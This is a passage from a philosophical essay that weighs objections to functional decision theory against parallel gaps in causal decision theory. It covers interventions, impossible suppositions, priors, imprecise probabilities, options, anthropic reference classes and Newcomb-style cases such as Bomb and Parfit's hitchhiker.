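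An intervention in the technical sense requires something that influences the act independently of its other causes, such as a researcher's random assignment in an experiment. Newcomb's problem may contain no such influence. Suppose Carl's disposition completely determines his choice, and the predictor errs only because he sees the disposition imperfectly. Then nothing influences the choice independently, but Carl still has a decision to make. Schwarz adds that robots face decisions too, and hardly anyone thinks they have a freedom that is independent of their causes.

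In other situations, interventions may exist but be of the wrong kind. If random electrical fluctuations in Carl's muscles sometimes make him take one box, those fluctuations meet the technical definition of an intervention. But conditioning on one of them would mean evaluating one-boxing as a muscle twitch rather than a choice.

The last difficulty comes from Reuben Stern and can arise even if suitable interventions exist. An agent is considering whether to smoke, and is certain that intervening to smoke has no effect on whether she gets cancer. She is equally confident in two hypotheses about the chances. On one, an intervention to smoke and cancer each have a chance of 0.9. On the other, each has a chance of 0.1. Learning that the intervention has happened makes her 90% confident in the first hypothesis, so her probability of cancer becomes

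$$0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.1=0.82.$$

If she learns that it hasn't happened, the same calculation gives 0.18. Smoking looks dangerous conditional on the intervention, although it makes no difference under every hypothesis she takes seriously.

Stern's remedy is for the agent to calculate separately within each causal hypothesis and then average the results using her present credences, as Lewis did. Cancer then has a probability of 0.5 whatever she does. Schwarz argues that an agent who does this can drop interventions. In Newcomb's problem, she only needs to distinguish the hypothesis that the box is full from the hypothesis that it is empty.

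Schwarz later qualified the argument. Causal models normally assign conditional probabilities that reflect the predictor's success rate. If the agent knows that rate, she arguably has to represent Newcomb's problem with a single hypothesis, on which one-boxing goes with a full box. Without interventions, that model favours one-boxing. She could avoid this by using a lopsided set of conditional probabilities, but Schwarz says that this amounts to building the causal relations into the probabilities. With causal graphs, the causal theorist still has to say, before calculating, that the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's choice.

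### The defenders' case for parity

Readers of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* raised both kinds of difficulty in June and July 2026. One commenter on the discussion site LessWrong granted that nobody knows at a foundational level how to construct a graph of logical dependencies, but thought almost the same was true of causal graphs. The commenter's reasons were that Pearl's definitions of causation are fairly circular and that it is unclear what an intervention fundamentally is. Another commenter asked, about Lewis's ordering, whether there is any fact about which world is closest among those where the agent acts differently.

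Demski made a related point in his 2019 comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He noted that CDT also takes a problem's causal structure as given, an observation he credited to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*. He argued that if FDT is incomplete because it doesn't explain how to find the dependencies in a problem, so is CDT. He allowed that a method for learning causal structure might seem easier to supply. In practice it is, since scientists have randomised trials and many statistical techniques for finding causes.

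Demski also used the comparison to respond to MacAskill's complaint that tiny physical changes can reverse FDT's advice. Causal structure can change abruptly as well. A small adjustment to a coin that determines which of two causal arrangements is in place can change CDT's recommendation from one act to another, even if the overall correlations remain the same. But this doesn't show that the two theories are equally clear about which side of such a change a given case is on.

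Demski also argued, more ambitiously, that physics is mathematics, so causal counterfactuals are ultimately counterfactuals about mathematics, and CDT needs the same theory of impossible suppositions that FDT does. Another commenter objected that physicists often describe a system by its state and the rules by which the state changes, and can then ask what would follow if the state were suddenly different. That question is well defined even if the change would violate physical law. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument, saying that "physics is math" is not enough to show that causal theorists have to deal with logical counterfactuals. His point about taking the structure as given didn't depend on this argument.

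### Causation from an agent's point of view

The closest precedent for the model-relative reply is the philosopher Huw Price's view that causation is relative to the perspective of a deliberating agent. The basic laws of physics barely distinguish the two directions of time, yet causes normally come before their effects. Price traces this to the situation of anyone deciding what to do, who treats the past as a source of information and the future as something her choice may affect. On his view, creatures that remembered our future and deliberated about our past would be right to call our effects causes.

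In earlier work with Peter Menzies, Huw Price compared causation to colour. Roughly, an object is red if it looks red to a normal observer in normal conditions, and one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. Both definitions refer to a type of creature, but individuals can still be wrong about what is red or what causes what.

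Causation shows that a relation can depend on a standpoint without being arbitrary. All human deliberators share an orientation in time that they cannot choose to reverse, so "smoking causes cancer" doesn't vary with the speaker. Nora and Omar share that orientation too, but they still disagree about instances. To avoid arbitrariness in the same way, a defender of FDT has to relativise instances to a standpoint that agents share rather than to each agent's opinions.

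Yudkowsky's argument about the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune suggests a candidate for the relevant standpoint, that of a reasoner who knows which machines will perform a computation but hasn't yet worked out its output. Her ignorance of the output would play the part that ignorance of the future plays in Price's account. From that standpoint, the inference test would determine what counts as an instance, and an agent who drew an arrow to her lesion would be mistaken. Reasoners of unequal ability, such as Ada and Bo, would still have different standpoints. This has no parallel in Price's account of people, since everyone's future lies in the same direction.

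Price's view supports one-boxing without a separate relation of subjunctive dependence, which is less convenient for FDT. He hopes to reconcile causal and evidential decision rules, taking as his model Lewis's account of the link between objective chance and rational confidence. On his view, causal beliefs should follow the evidential connections that remain when an agent regards her act as a free choice. If choosing one box would still be good evidence that the box is full, she can properly say that her choice brings about the million. A defender of FDT who relies on Price therefore moves back towards the conditional reading, and has to show that the correlation with the lesion disappears when the agent deliberates while the correlation with the twin remains.

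### Possible and impossible suppositions

Critics of FDT reply that FDT and CDT require different kinds of supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that causal theorists also imagine the impossible, since they suppose that the agent's act changes while her decision function's output stays the same. Schwarz answers that nobody has to suppose this. When we ask what would happen if Carl took one box, we imagine his decision function outputting "one-box", with the money where it was. He says that the theories of Lewis, James Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly don't appeal to impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary acts, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either. The 2026 essay quotes this answer with approval and adds that CDT holds fixed only what doesn't causally depend on the act, so it never requires us to imagine that the initial conditions determine one act while the agent does another.

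That last claim needs some qualification. Lewis's closest world does match ours in its distant past, and if our laws are deterministic, that past and our laws together determine that Carl takes both boxes. Lewis handles this by letting our laws fail in one small spot in that world. The neurons violate our laws there, but they break no exceptionless regularity of their own world, so the supposition is physically strange but logically consistent.

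FDT in its original form supposes that a particular mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and ordering worlds by closeness gives little help in evaluating that supposition. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* applies the ordering to an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the sum 6288 + 1048 = 7336. MacAskill says that the closest world in which this sum is false would have radically different laws of nature, because laws depend on mathematics, and that perhaps every proposition would be true in it, since anything follows from a contradiction. He expects such a world to contain no atoms and nothing of value, so it isn't the kind of world an FDT agent is meant to consider when choosing between boxes.

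Schwarz makes a similar point with the mathematician's proof by contradiction. Someone who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including absurdities. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that the function outputs "two-box" would imply both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT recommends a different act in one problem may assume that its advice in other problems is unchanged. If not, the theory could tell her to choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. Lewis's rule about matching the past doesn't help, because a mathematical function has no past.

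A defender can avoid much of this by changing the supposition. Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have the agent suppose that *she is the kind of agent who one-boxes*, which could easily have been true. Kocurek's suggestion about whichever algorithm the agent would be using has the same effect. On either version, FDT's suppositions are as consistent as CDT's, but the agent still has to say which other systems would differ along with her, which was MacAskill's question.

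### How far the parallel holds

The orderings that causal theorists accept hold the past fixed until about the time of the act. In Newcomb's problem the prediction happened well before then, so these orderings all favour two-boxing, and in the twin prisoner's dilemma they all favour defecting. The vagueness is confined to odd cases like the scanner, whereas MacAskill's indeterminacy also affects Newcomb's problem. If any interpretation of a simulation's outputs is as good as any other, even a predictor who runs an exact copy of Fiona gives her no reason to choose one act over the other.

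A defender of FDT can object that causal theorists agree only because they bar Horgan's reading, which people do find natural when the predictor is very good, and that FDT should be allowed to bar unhelpful interpretations too. This is a fair request. If the inference test limits which interpretations are admissible, the sharpenings agree about exact copies.

A bar on backtracking has advantages, though. It is a rule about time that anyone can apply to a new case without already knowing the verdict, and people rely on it whenever they ask what would happen if they struck a match. The corresponding rule for FDT works best for identical programs and gives less guidance as the programs diverge. The table compares the two theories with these restrictions in place.

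| Case | CDT, past held fixed | FDT, inference required |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor runs an exact simulation | Sharpenings agree: two-box | Sharpenings agree: one-box |
| Twin runs the same program | Sharpenings agree: defect | Sharpenings agree: cooperate |
| Predictor uses a rough model of the agent | Sharpenings agree: two-box | Sharpenings can disagree |
| Scanner reads the brain just before the hand moves | Sharpenings disagree | Sharpenings agree: one-box |

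The last row assumes that the scanner picks up the process that produces the choice. An FDT agent can infer the scanner's reading from her own output without asking when the closest worlds begin to differ, so FDT is the more definite theory in this case.

The rough predictor is the more important case. MacAskill thinks that in the vast majority of ways a predictor could work, the predictor neither runs nor represents the agent's algorithm. Suppose a psychologist predicts Fiona correctly 70% of the time from a simplified picture of how she reasons. If the picture counts as representing her function, one-boxing gains her $399,000 in expectation. If it is only a source of correlations, two-boxing gains her $1,000. If Fiona is merely unsure which description is true, she should one-box, because even a low credence in the first is enough to favor it. That reasoning doesn't settle her choice if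 both descriptions are admissible sharpenings.

FDT's own "do" operation is also vague, and this affects one of its showcase problems, Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in a desert and takes you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 on arrival. You are now in town and must decide whether to pay. *Operationalizing FDT* distinguishes four procedures, according to whether the agent cuts the links from the causes of her output and whether she forgets what she knows about things downstream of it, such as having reached the town. Under the two procedures without forgetting, she doesn't pay unless she has some separate commitment to do so. Under the two with forgetting, she pays. She also pays under Yudkowsky and Soares's own rule, which recomputes everything downstream. The two procedures with forgetting lead to different choices in other problems, and according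 to the essay it is unclear which is better.

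## Comparison with priors, options and reference classes

EDT, CDT and FDT all need prior probabilities and a list of available acts, but supply neither. An agent who might be one of several observers must also decide which of the others count as like her. A defender of FDT can point out that the theory's critics already accept these gaps. As with the gap in causal counterfactuals, it matters whether each one affects the cases that motivate a theory and whether it changes the recommended act there.

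### Priors

Demski compares logical counterfactuals with priors in his comments on MacAskill's critique. MacAskill had called FDT "deeply indeterminate", and Demski says that a Bayesian already regards the probabilities that represent a decision problem as deeply indeterminate too. Some freedom in logical counterfactuals should therefore bother a Bayesian less than it bothers MacAskill. But Demski concedes that having "lots of degrees of freedom to mess ourselves up with" is no reason to welcome more of them.

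Evidence usually makes the choice of prior matter less. Suppose Nora and Omar watch a coin of unknown bias. Nora starts out as if she had already seen two tosses, one of them heads, and Omar as if he had seen ten, one of them heads. Her probability of heads on the next toss is 50% and his is 10%. After 1,000 real tosses with 830 heads, hers is 82.9% and his is 82.3%. If they disagree about whether a predictor simulates people or reads a gene, a well-designed trial can bring their views together in the same way. But once they both know how the predictor's machine works and disagree only about whether it computes Nora's function, they have no further evidence to gather.

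The comparison with priors therefore justifies disagreement about what the predictor does, but not about how to classify it. Priors don't always converge either, because two hypotheses can predict the same observations, like Nora's two theories of the stranger who cooperates 60% of the time. In such cases the Bayesian also has an unsolved problem, but that doesn't solve FDT's.

Demski's concession matters most when the options have similar expected values. In the version of Newcomb's problem with $2,000 in the predictor's box, suppose that Fiona's credence in the dependence is fixed at 0.6, but her evidence allows any estimate from 95% to 99% for the predictor's accuracy if the dependence exists. One-boxing is then better by between $80 and $176, so her choice of estimate doesn't change which option is better. If the evidence also allows any credence in the dependence from 0.5 to 0.7, the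 advantage of one-boxing ranges from −$100 to $372, and reasonable people can choose differently.

### Probabilities without an exact value

Some philosophers think an agent with little evidence shouldn't have an exact probability. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010) gives the example of a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems odd to say the probability that the next object will be toothpaste is 54% or 18%, and more natural to give a range, such as 10% to 80%. Someone who can't say whether a psychologist's rough picture of her counts as running her decision function might also want to give a range for the probability that it does.

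Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent never has such a range, because no good rule tells her how to act on it. Let *H* be the claim that the next object is toothpaste. A bookmaker tells the agent that he will offer her two bets in quick succession:

- Bet A costs her $10 if *H* is true and pays her $15 if it is false.
- Bet B pays her $15 if *H* is true and costs her $10 if it is false.

If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever comes out of the bag, so it would be foolish to refuse both. An agent with an exact probability never refuses both, because she accepts Bet A if her probability of *H* is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But an agent whose range is 10% to 80% finds each bet good at some points in her range and bad at others. If she is allowed to do anything that is best at some point in the range, she may refuse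 Bet A and then Bet B.

A stricter rule would have her bet as if her probability for *H* were 45%, the midpoint of her range. A ticket that pays $100 if *H* is true would then be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga replies that if the evidence is too thin to fix an exact probability, it is also too thin to fix an exact price.

Another proposal is that her range narrows when she acts. Refusing Bet A would leave her with a range of 60% to 80%, so she would accept Bet B. Elga objects that someone who put on a rain poncho would then have to become more confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

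Williams's treatment of indeterminacy has a similar structure, since Fiona must keep the interpretation on which she took one box. But Elga's objection has less force against it. Whether it rains is a matter of fact, and the poncho is irrelevant to it. By hypothesis, Fiona's two interpretations don't differ on any fact, so she can settle on one without pretending to have learned something.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's argument relies on assumptions that are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. In another reply, *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* treats the agent's set of probability functions like a vague word, so that an act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function in the set.

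In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts that his argument fails against one rule, which is to choose the act whose lowest expected payoff is highest. An agent with the widest possible range who follows this rule can foresee that she would refuse Bet B if she had refused Bet A. If she had accepted Bet A, she would accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee her $5. She can foresee this too, so she accepts both. However, the same rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

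Imprecise probabilities thus do little to defend FDT. Philosophers still dispute whether they are rational, and their defenders have to provide a rule for choosing. Elga's conclusion is still useful to the model-relative reply, because he requires only that each agent's probabilities be exact and says explicitly that the same evidence may permit several exact probability functions. His argument allows Nora to have a credence of 0.3 in a dependence while Omar has a credence of 0.5. It favours agents with a definite world model, but it doesn't answer the complaint that another agent's model may be different.

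### What counts as an available act

Hedden points out that Bayesian methods are easy to apply to roulette because the game supplies the probabilities, payoffs and possible bets. In everyday life, somebody has to specify the options. According to Portmore's *What Are Our Options?*, which option is best depends on how broadly we construe the options.

Suppose Nora can enrol on a course for $100. Finishing it would be worth $1,000 to her, and she is able to finish it, but she would give up after a week. If "enrol and finish" is one of her options today, it is worth $900 and she should enrol. If her only options today are "enrol" and "stay away", enrolling would lose her $100, so she should stay away. Her probabilities and preferences are the same in both cases.

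Hedden's *Options and the Subjective Ought* (2012) sets three conditions on an agent's options, for the purpose of deciding what she ought to do given her own information. An act is an option for her only if she is able to do it and only if she believes she can. Her options must also depend only on her state of mind. To support the last condition, Hedden imagines Jane facing a raging creek that she is able to cross, and a twin in exactly the same state of mind who faces a similar creek but can't cross it. If crossing were an option only for Jane, neither woman could tell what her options were. If both turned back, Jane would be open to criticism and her twin would not, although they had thought and done the same. Hedden concludes that options are decisions. Jane and her twin can each *decide* to cross, even though only Jane is able to cross.

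Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that Hedden's conditions can't all hold. For any agent, there could be a duplicate in the same state of mind who is about to be hit by a bus she hasn't seen. The duplicate has no time even to make a decision, so by the ability condition she has no options. If options depended only on a person's state of mind, the original agent would have none either, and neither would anyone else. Koon keeps the ability condition, rejects the claim that options depend only on state of mind, and accepts that people can be mistaken about what their options are.

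The model-relative reply includes a condition similar to Hedden's last one. Two agents with the same world model get the same advice, even if one faces a predictor who simulates her and the other faces a predictor who reads a gene. Koon's argument doesn't count against this, because an agent can easily act on a false belief about a predictor but can't take an option she doesn't have. Advice may therefore depend on her beliefs about instances without depending on the facts about them.

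The ability condition causes more trouble for FDT. An FDT agent chooses among outputs of her decision function. If it is mathematically necessary that the function outputs "one-box", it is hard to see in what sense she is able to make it output "two-box". On a strict reading, she has only one option. A causal decision theorist in a deterministic world has a milder form of this problem, and can say that Carl is able to take one box because he would if he decided to. An FDT agent can say something similar only if she adopts Kocurek's reading of "my decision algorithm" as whichever algorithm she is using.

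Everyone agrees that the agent in Newcomb's problem can take one box or both, so the dispute about what counts as an option mostly doesn't affect that problem. It does affect marginal cases, such as the scanner that reads Carl's brain just before his hand moves, where his advice depends on whether his act is the decision or the movement. FDT is also imprecise about options and has a further difficulty about outputs, so the comparison shows a second defect in FDT and doesn't excuse either one.

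### Observers like oneself

A closer parallel is reasoning about one's own existence. Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) examines what people may infer from existing as observers of a certain kind. Under its central principle, the self-sampling assumption, an observer should reason as if she were a random sample from her reference class, the group of observers she counts as relevantly like her.

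Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one human in a closed room. If it lands tails, he creates one human and nine thinking robots, each in a separate room. You wake up knowing all this and find that you are human. If your reference class includes the robots, you had only one chance in ten of being human after tails, and you were certain to be human after heads. Your probability of heads should therefore be

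$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.1}=\frac{10}{11}\approx 0.91.$$

If your reference class contains only humans, you were certain to be human whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at 0.5. A ticket that pays $100 on heads is then a bad buy at $70, but it is a good buy for someone who also counts the robots.

Bostrom limits the choice of reference class. A class that contains only observers with identical experiences is too narrow, because in a large enough universe somebody will have any given experience by chance, and so no observation would favour one theory of the universe over another. He also gives reasons against including every observer. Between these extremes he leaves room for judgement, which he compares to the latitude Bayesians allow in priors. People may reasonably choose somewhat different classes, but an argument deserves more trust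 if it gives the same result for every reasonable class.

The choice of reference class can affect Newcomb's problem even for a causal decision theorist. The orderings of possible worlds that favour two-boxing take for granted that Carl is outside the predictor's simulation. Suppose instead that Carl can't tell whether he is the real Carl or the simulation, and that he wants the real Carl to be rich. If he is the simulation, his choice *causes* the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty. Let *r* be his credence that he is the simulation. One-boxing then gains the real Carl $1,000,000 with probability *r* and costs him $1,000 with probability 1 − *r*. CDT therefore tells Carl to take one box if

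$$1{,}000{,}000\,r>1{,}000\,(1-r),\quad\text{that is, if}\quad r>\frac{1}{1001}.$$

If the simulation belongs to his reference class, *r* is one half and he takes one box. If it doesn't, *r* is 0 and he takes both. The threshold for *r* is about 0.001, the same as for Fiona's credence that the prediction depends on her function. So a causal decision theorist who takes this possibility seriously needs to know whether the simulation is an observer like Carl. This question is very close to MacAskill's question about algorithms.

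The two questions could still have different kinds of answer. Many people think there is a fact about whether anyone is having experiences inside the simulation, even if it is hard to discover, whereas MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which algorithm the simulation runs. Demski wants to answer the two questions together. He thinks a theory of what depends on an agent's choice should also determine which systems she might be, because he can't see what else would determine that.

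A critic challenged this with the example of a box that always prints "true". A reliable predictor tells an agent that the box's output will match her answer, so she has reason to link the two, yet the box hardly seems to be a place where she might find herself. The critic concluded that such links depend more on what the agent knows than on what the box is. Demski was inclined to agree that they depend on her knowledge, but replied that the predictor must have learned about her somehow, perhaps by watching her make similar decisions. Her reasoning would then be part of the history that produced the match, though not in the box itself. He remained uncertain because of the "large ambiguity" of concepts such as "instance of an agent".

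If Demski is right to tie the questions together, pointing to reference classes doesn't excuse FDT's looseness, because they are part of the same unsolved problem. But critics who rely on anthropic reasoning can't dismiss the question of which systems are like them as peculiar to FDT. A defender of FDT can also apply Bostrom's advice about arguments and put most trust in verdicts that hold for every reasonable list of the agent's instances. One-boxing against an exact simulation is a good candidate, but a verdict about a twin whose program differs in one important line is not.

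### A tiny change that reverses the advice

MacAskill's discontinuity objection is separate from his indeterminacy objection. It concerns a mechanism that becomes a full predictor through a series of tiny changes, and FDT's advice must flip at one of them. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* also raises intermediate cases, such as a very unsophisticated agent who fills the boxes without understanding what she is doing.

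Demski answers that every theory on which agents maximise something has switches of this kind. If one act has an expected value of 0.999 and another 1, the agent should choose the second, and a tiny change in the numbers would reverse that. Similarly, if one of two equally good hotels charges $100 a night and the other starts at $99 and raises its price by a cent a day, there is one day on which a traveller should switch. Nobody thinks this makes it irrational to prefer the cheaper hotel.

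The answer works for MacAskill's series if dependence comes in degrees. Suppose the series has 10,000 steps, and each step raises Fiona's credence that the prediction depends on her function by 0.0001. With $1,000,000 in the predictor's box, each step adds $98 to the advantage of one-boxing. After 10 steps two-boxing is still better by $20, and after 11 steps one-boxing is better by $78. The verdict changes abruptly, but a mistake near the switch costs her very little. Yudkowsky and Soares's remarks about imperfect predictors suggest they would accept degrees of dependence.

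The answer is less convincing if dependence is all or nothing. The advantage of one-boxing would then jump from −$1,000 to $979,000 at a single step, although the machine had barely changed. Causal structure can change just as abruptly, as when a wire breaks and a switch can no longer fire a missile, but there the physical difference is obvious because the current stops. A defender of all-or-nothing dependence would have to identify a comparable difference at the step where the machine begins to run Fiona's algorithm.

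Even if this answer succeeds, it doesn't address indeterminacy. The traveller knows both prices, and the calculation about the series needs a definite credence at each step. MacAskill's indeterminacy concerns a single step, at which different readings of the same machine favour different acts. The traveller would have a comparable problem if the second hotel displayed the number 100 without a currency. He could be quite sure that he should change hotels at some price and still have no idea whether this one is cheaper.

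### Verdicts with no fact behind them

A defender of FDT might accept that there is sometimes no fact about which act is rational. Bales defends this view for the dispute between CDT and EDT in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*. He argues that rational permissibility is indeterminate, and that each theory corresponds to one sharpening of it. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is permissible on the evidential sharpening and two-boxing on the causal one, so it is indeterminate which an agent may do. Anyone who accepts this can't object to FDT simply because its verdicts are sometimes indeterminate.

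An agent who accepts such indeterminacy still has to choose, and one rule is to add up each act's values across the sharpenings. One-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing on the evidential sharpening and $1,000 less on the causal one, so she takes one box. The rule would also favour one-boxing if the two sharpenings were Fiona's two interpretations of the simulation. But it works only if the two amounts are comparable. Like Randomize, it also requires a way to count sharpenings, which is easier for two decision theories than for implementation mappings.

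Bales's view also gives FDT no support where FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives an example called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, which is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that she would take the right one. It left a note saying that the bomb is in the left box. FDT recommends the left box, because if the agent's function output "left", the simulation would almost certainly have output it too, and there would be no bomb. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100.

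If those two theories are the only sharpenings, taking the left box is determinately irrational. So is one-boxing when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, and so is paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the town. These are the cases where FDT disagrees with both of its rivals. A defender could propose FDT as a third sharpening of rational permissibility. But a sharpening has to give a definite verdict in each case, and if MacAskill is right, FDT gives one only after someone chooses how to interpret the predictor's simulation. The defender would then have to add a separate sharpening for each admissible interpretation, and under some interpretations FDT would recommend paying the $100.
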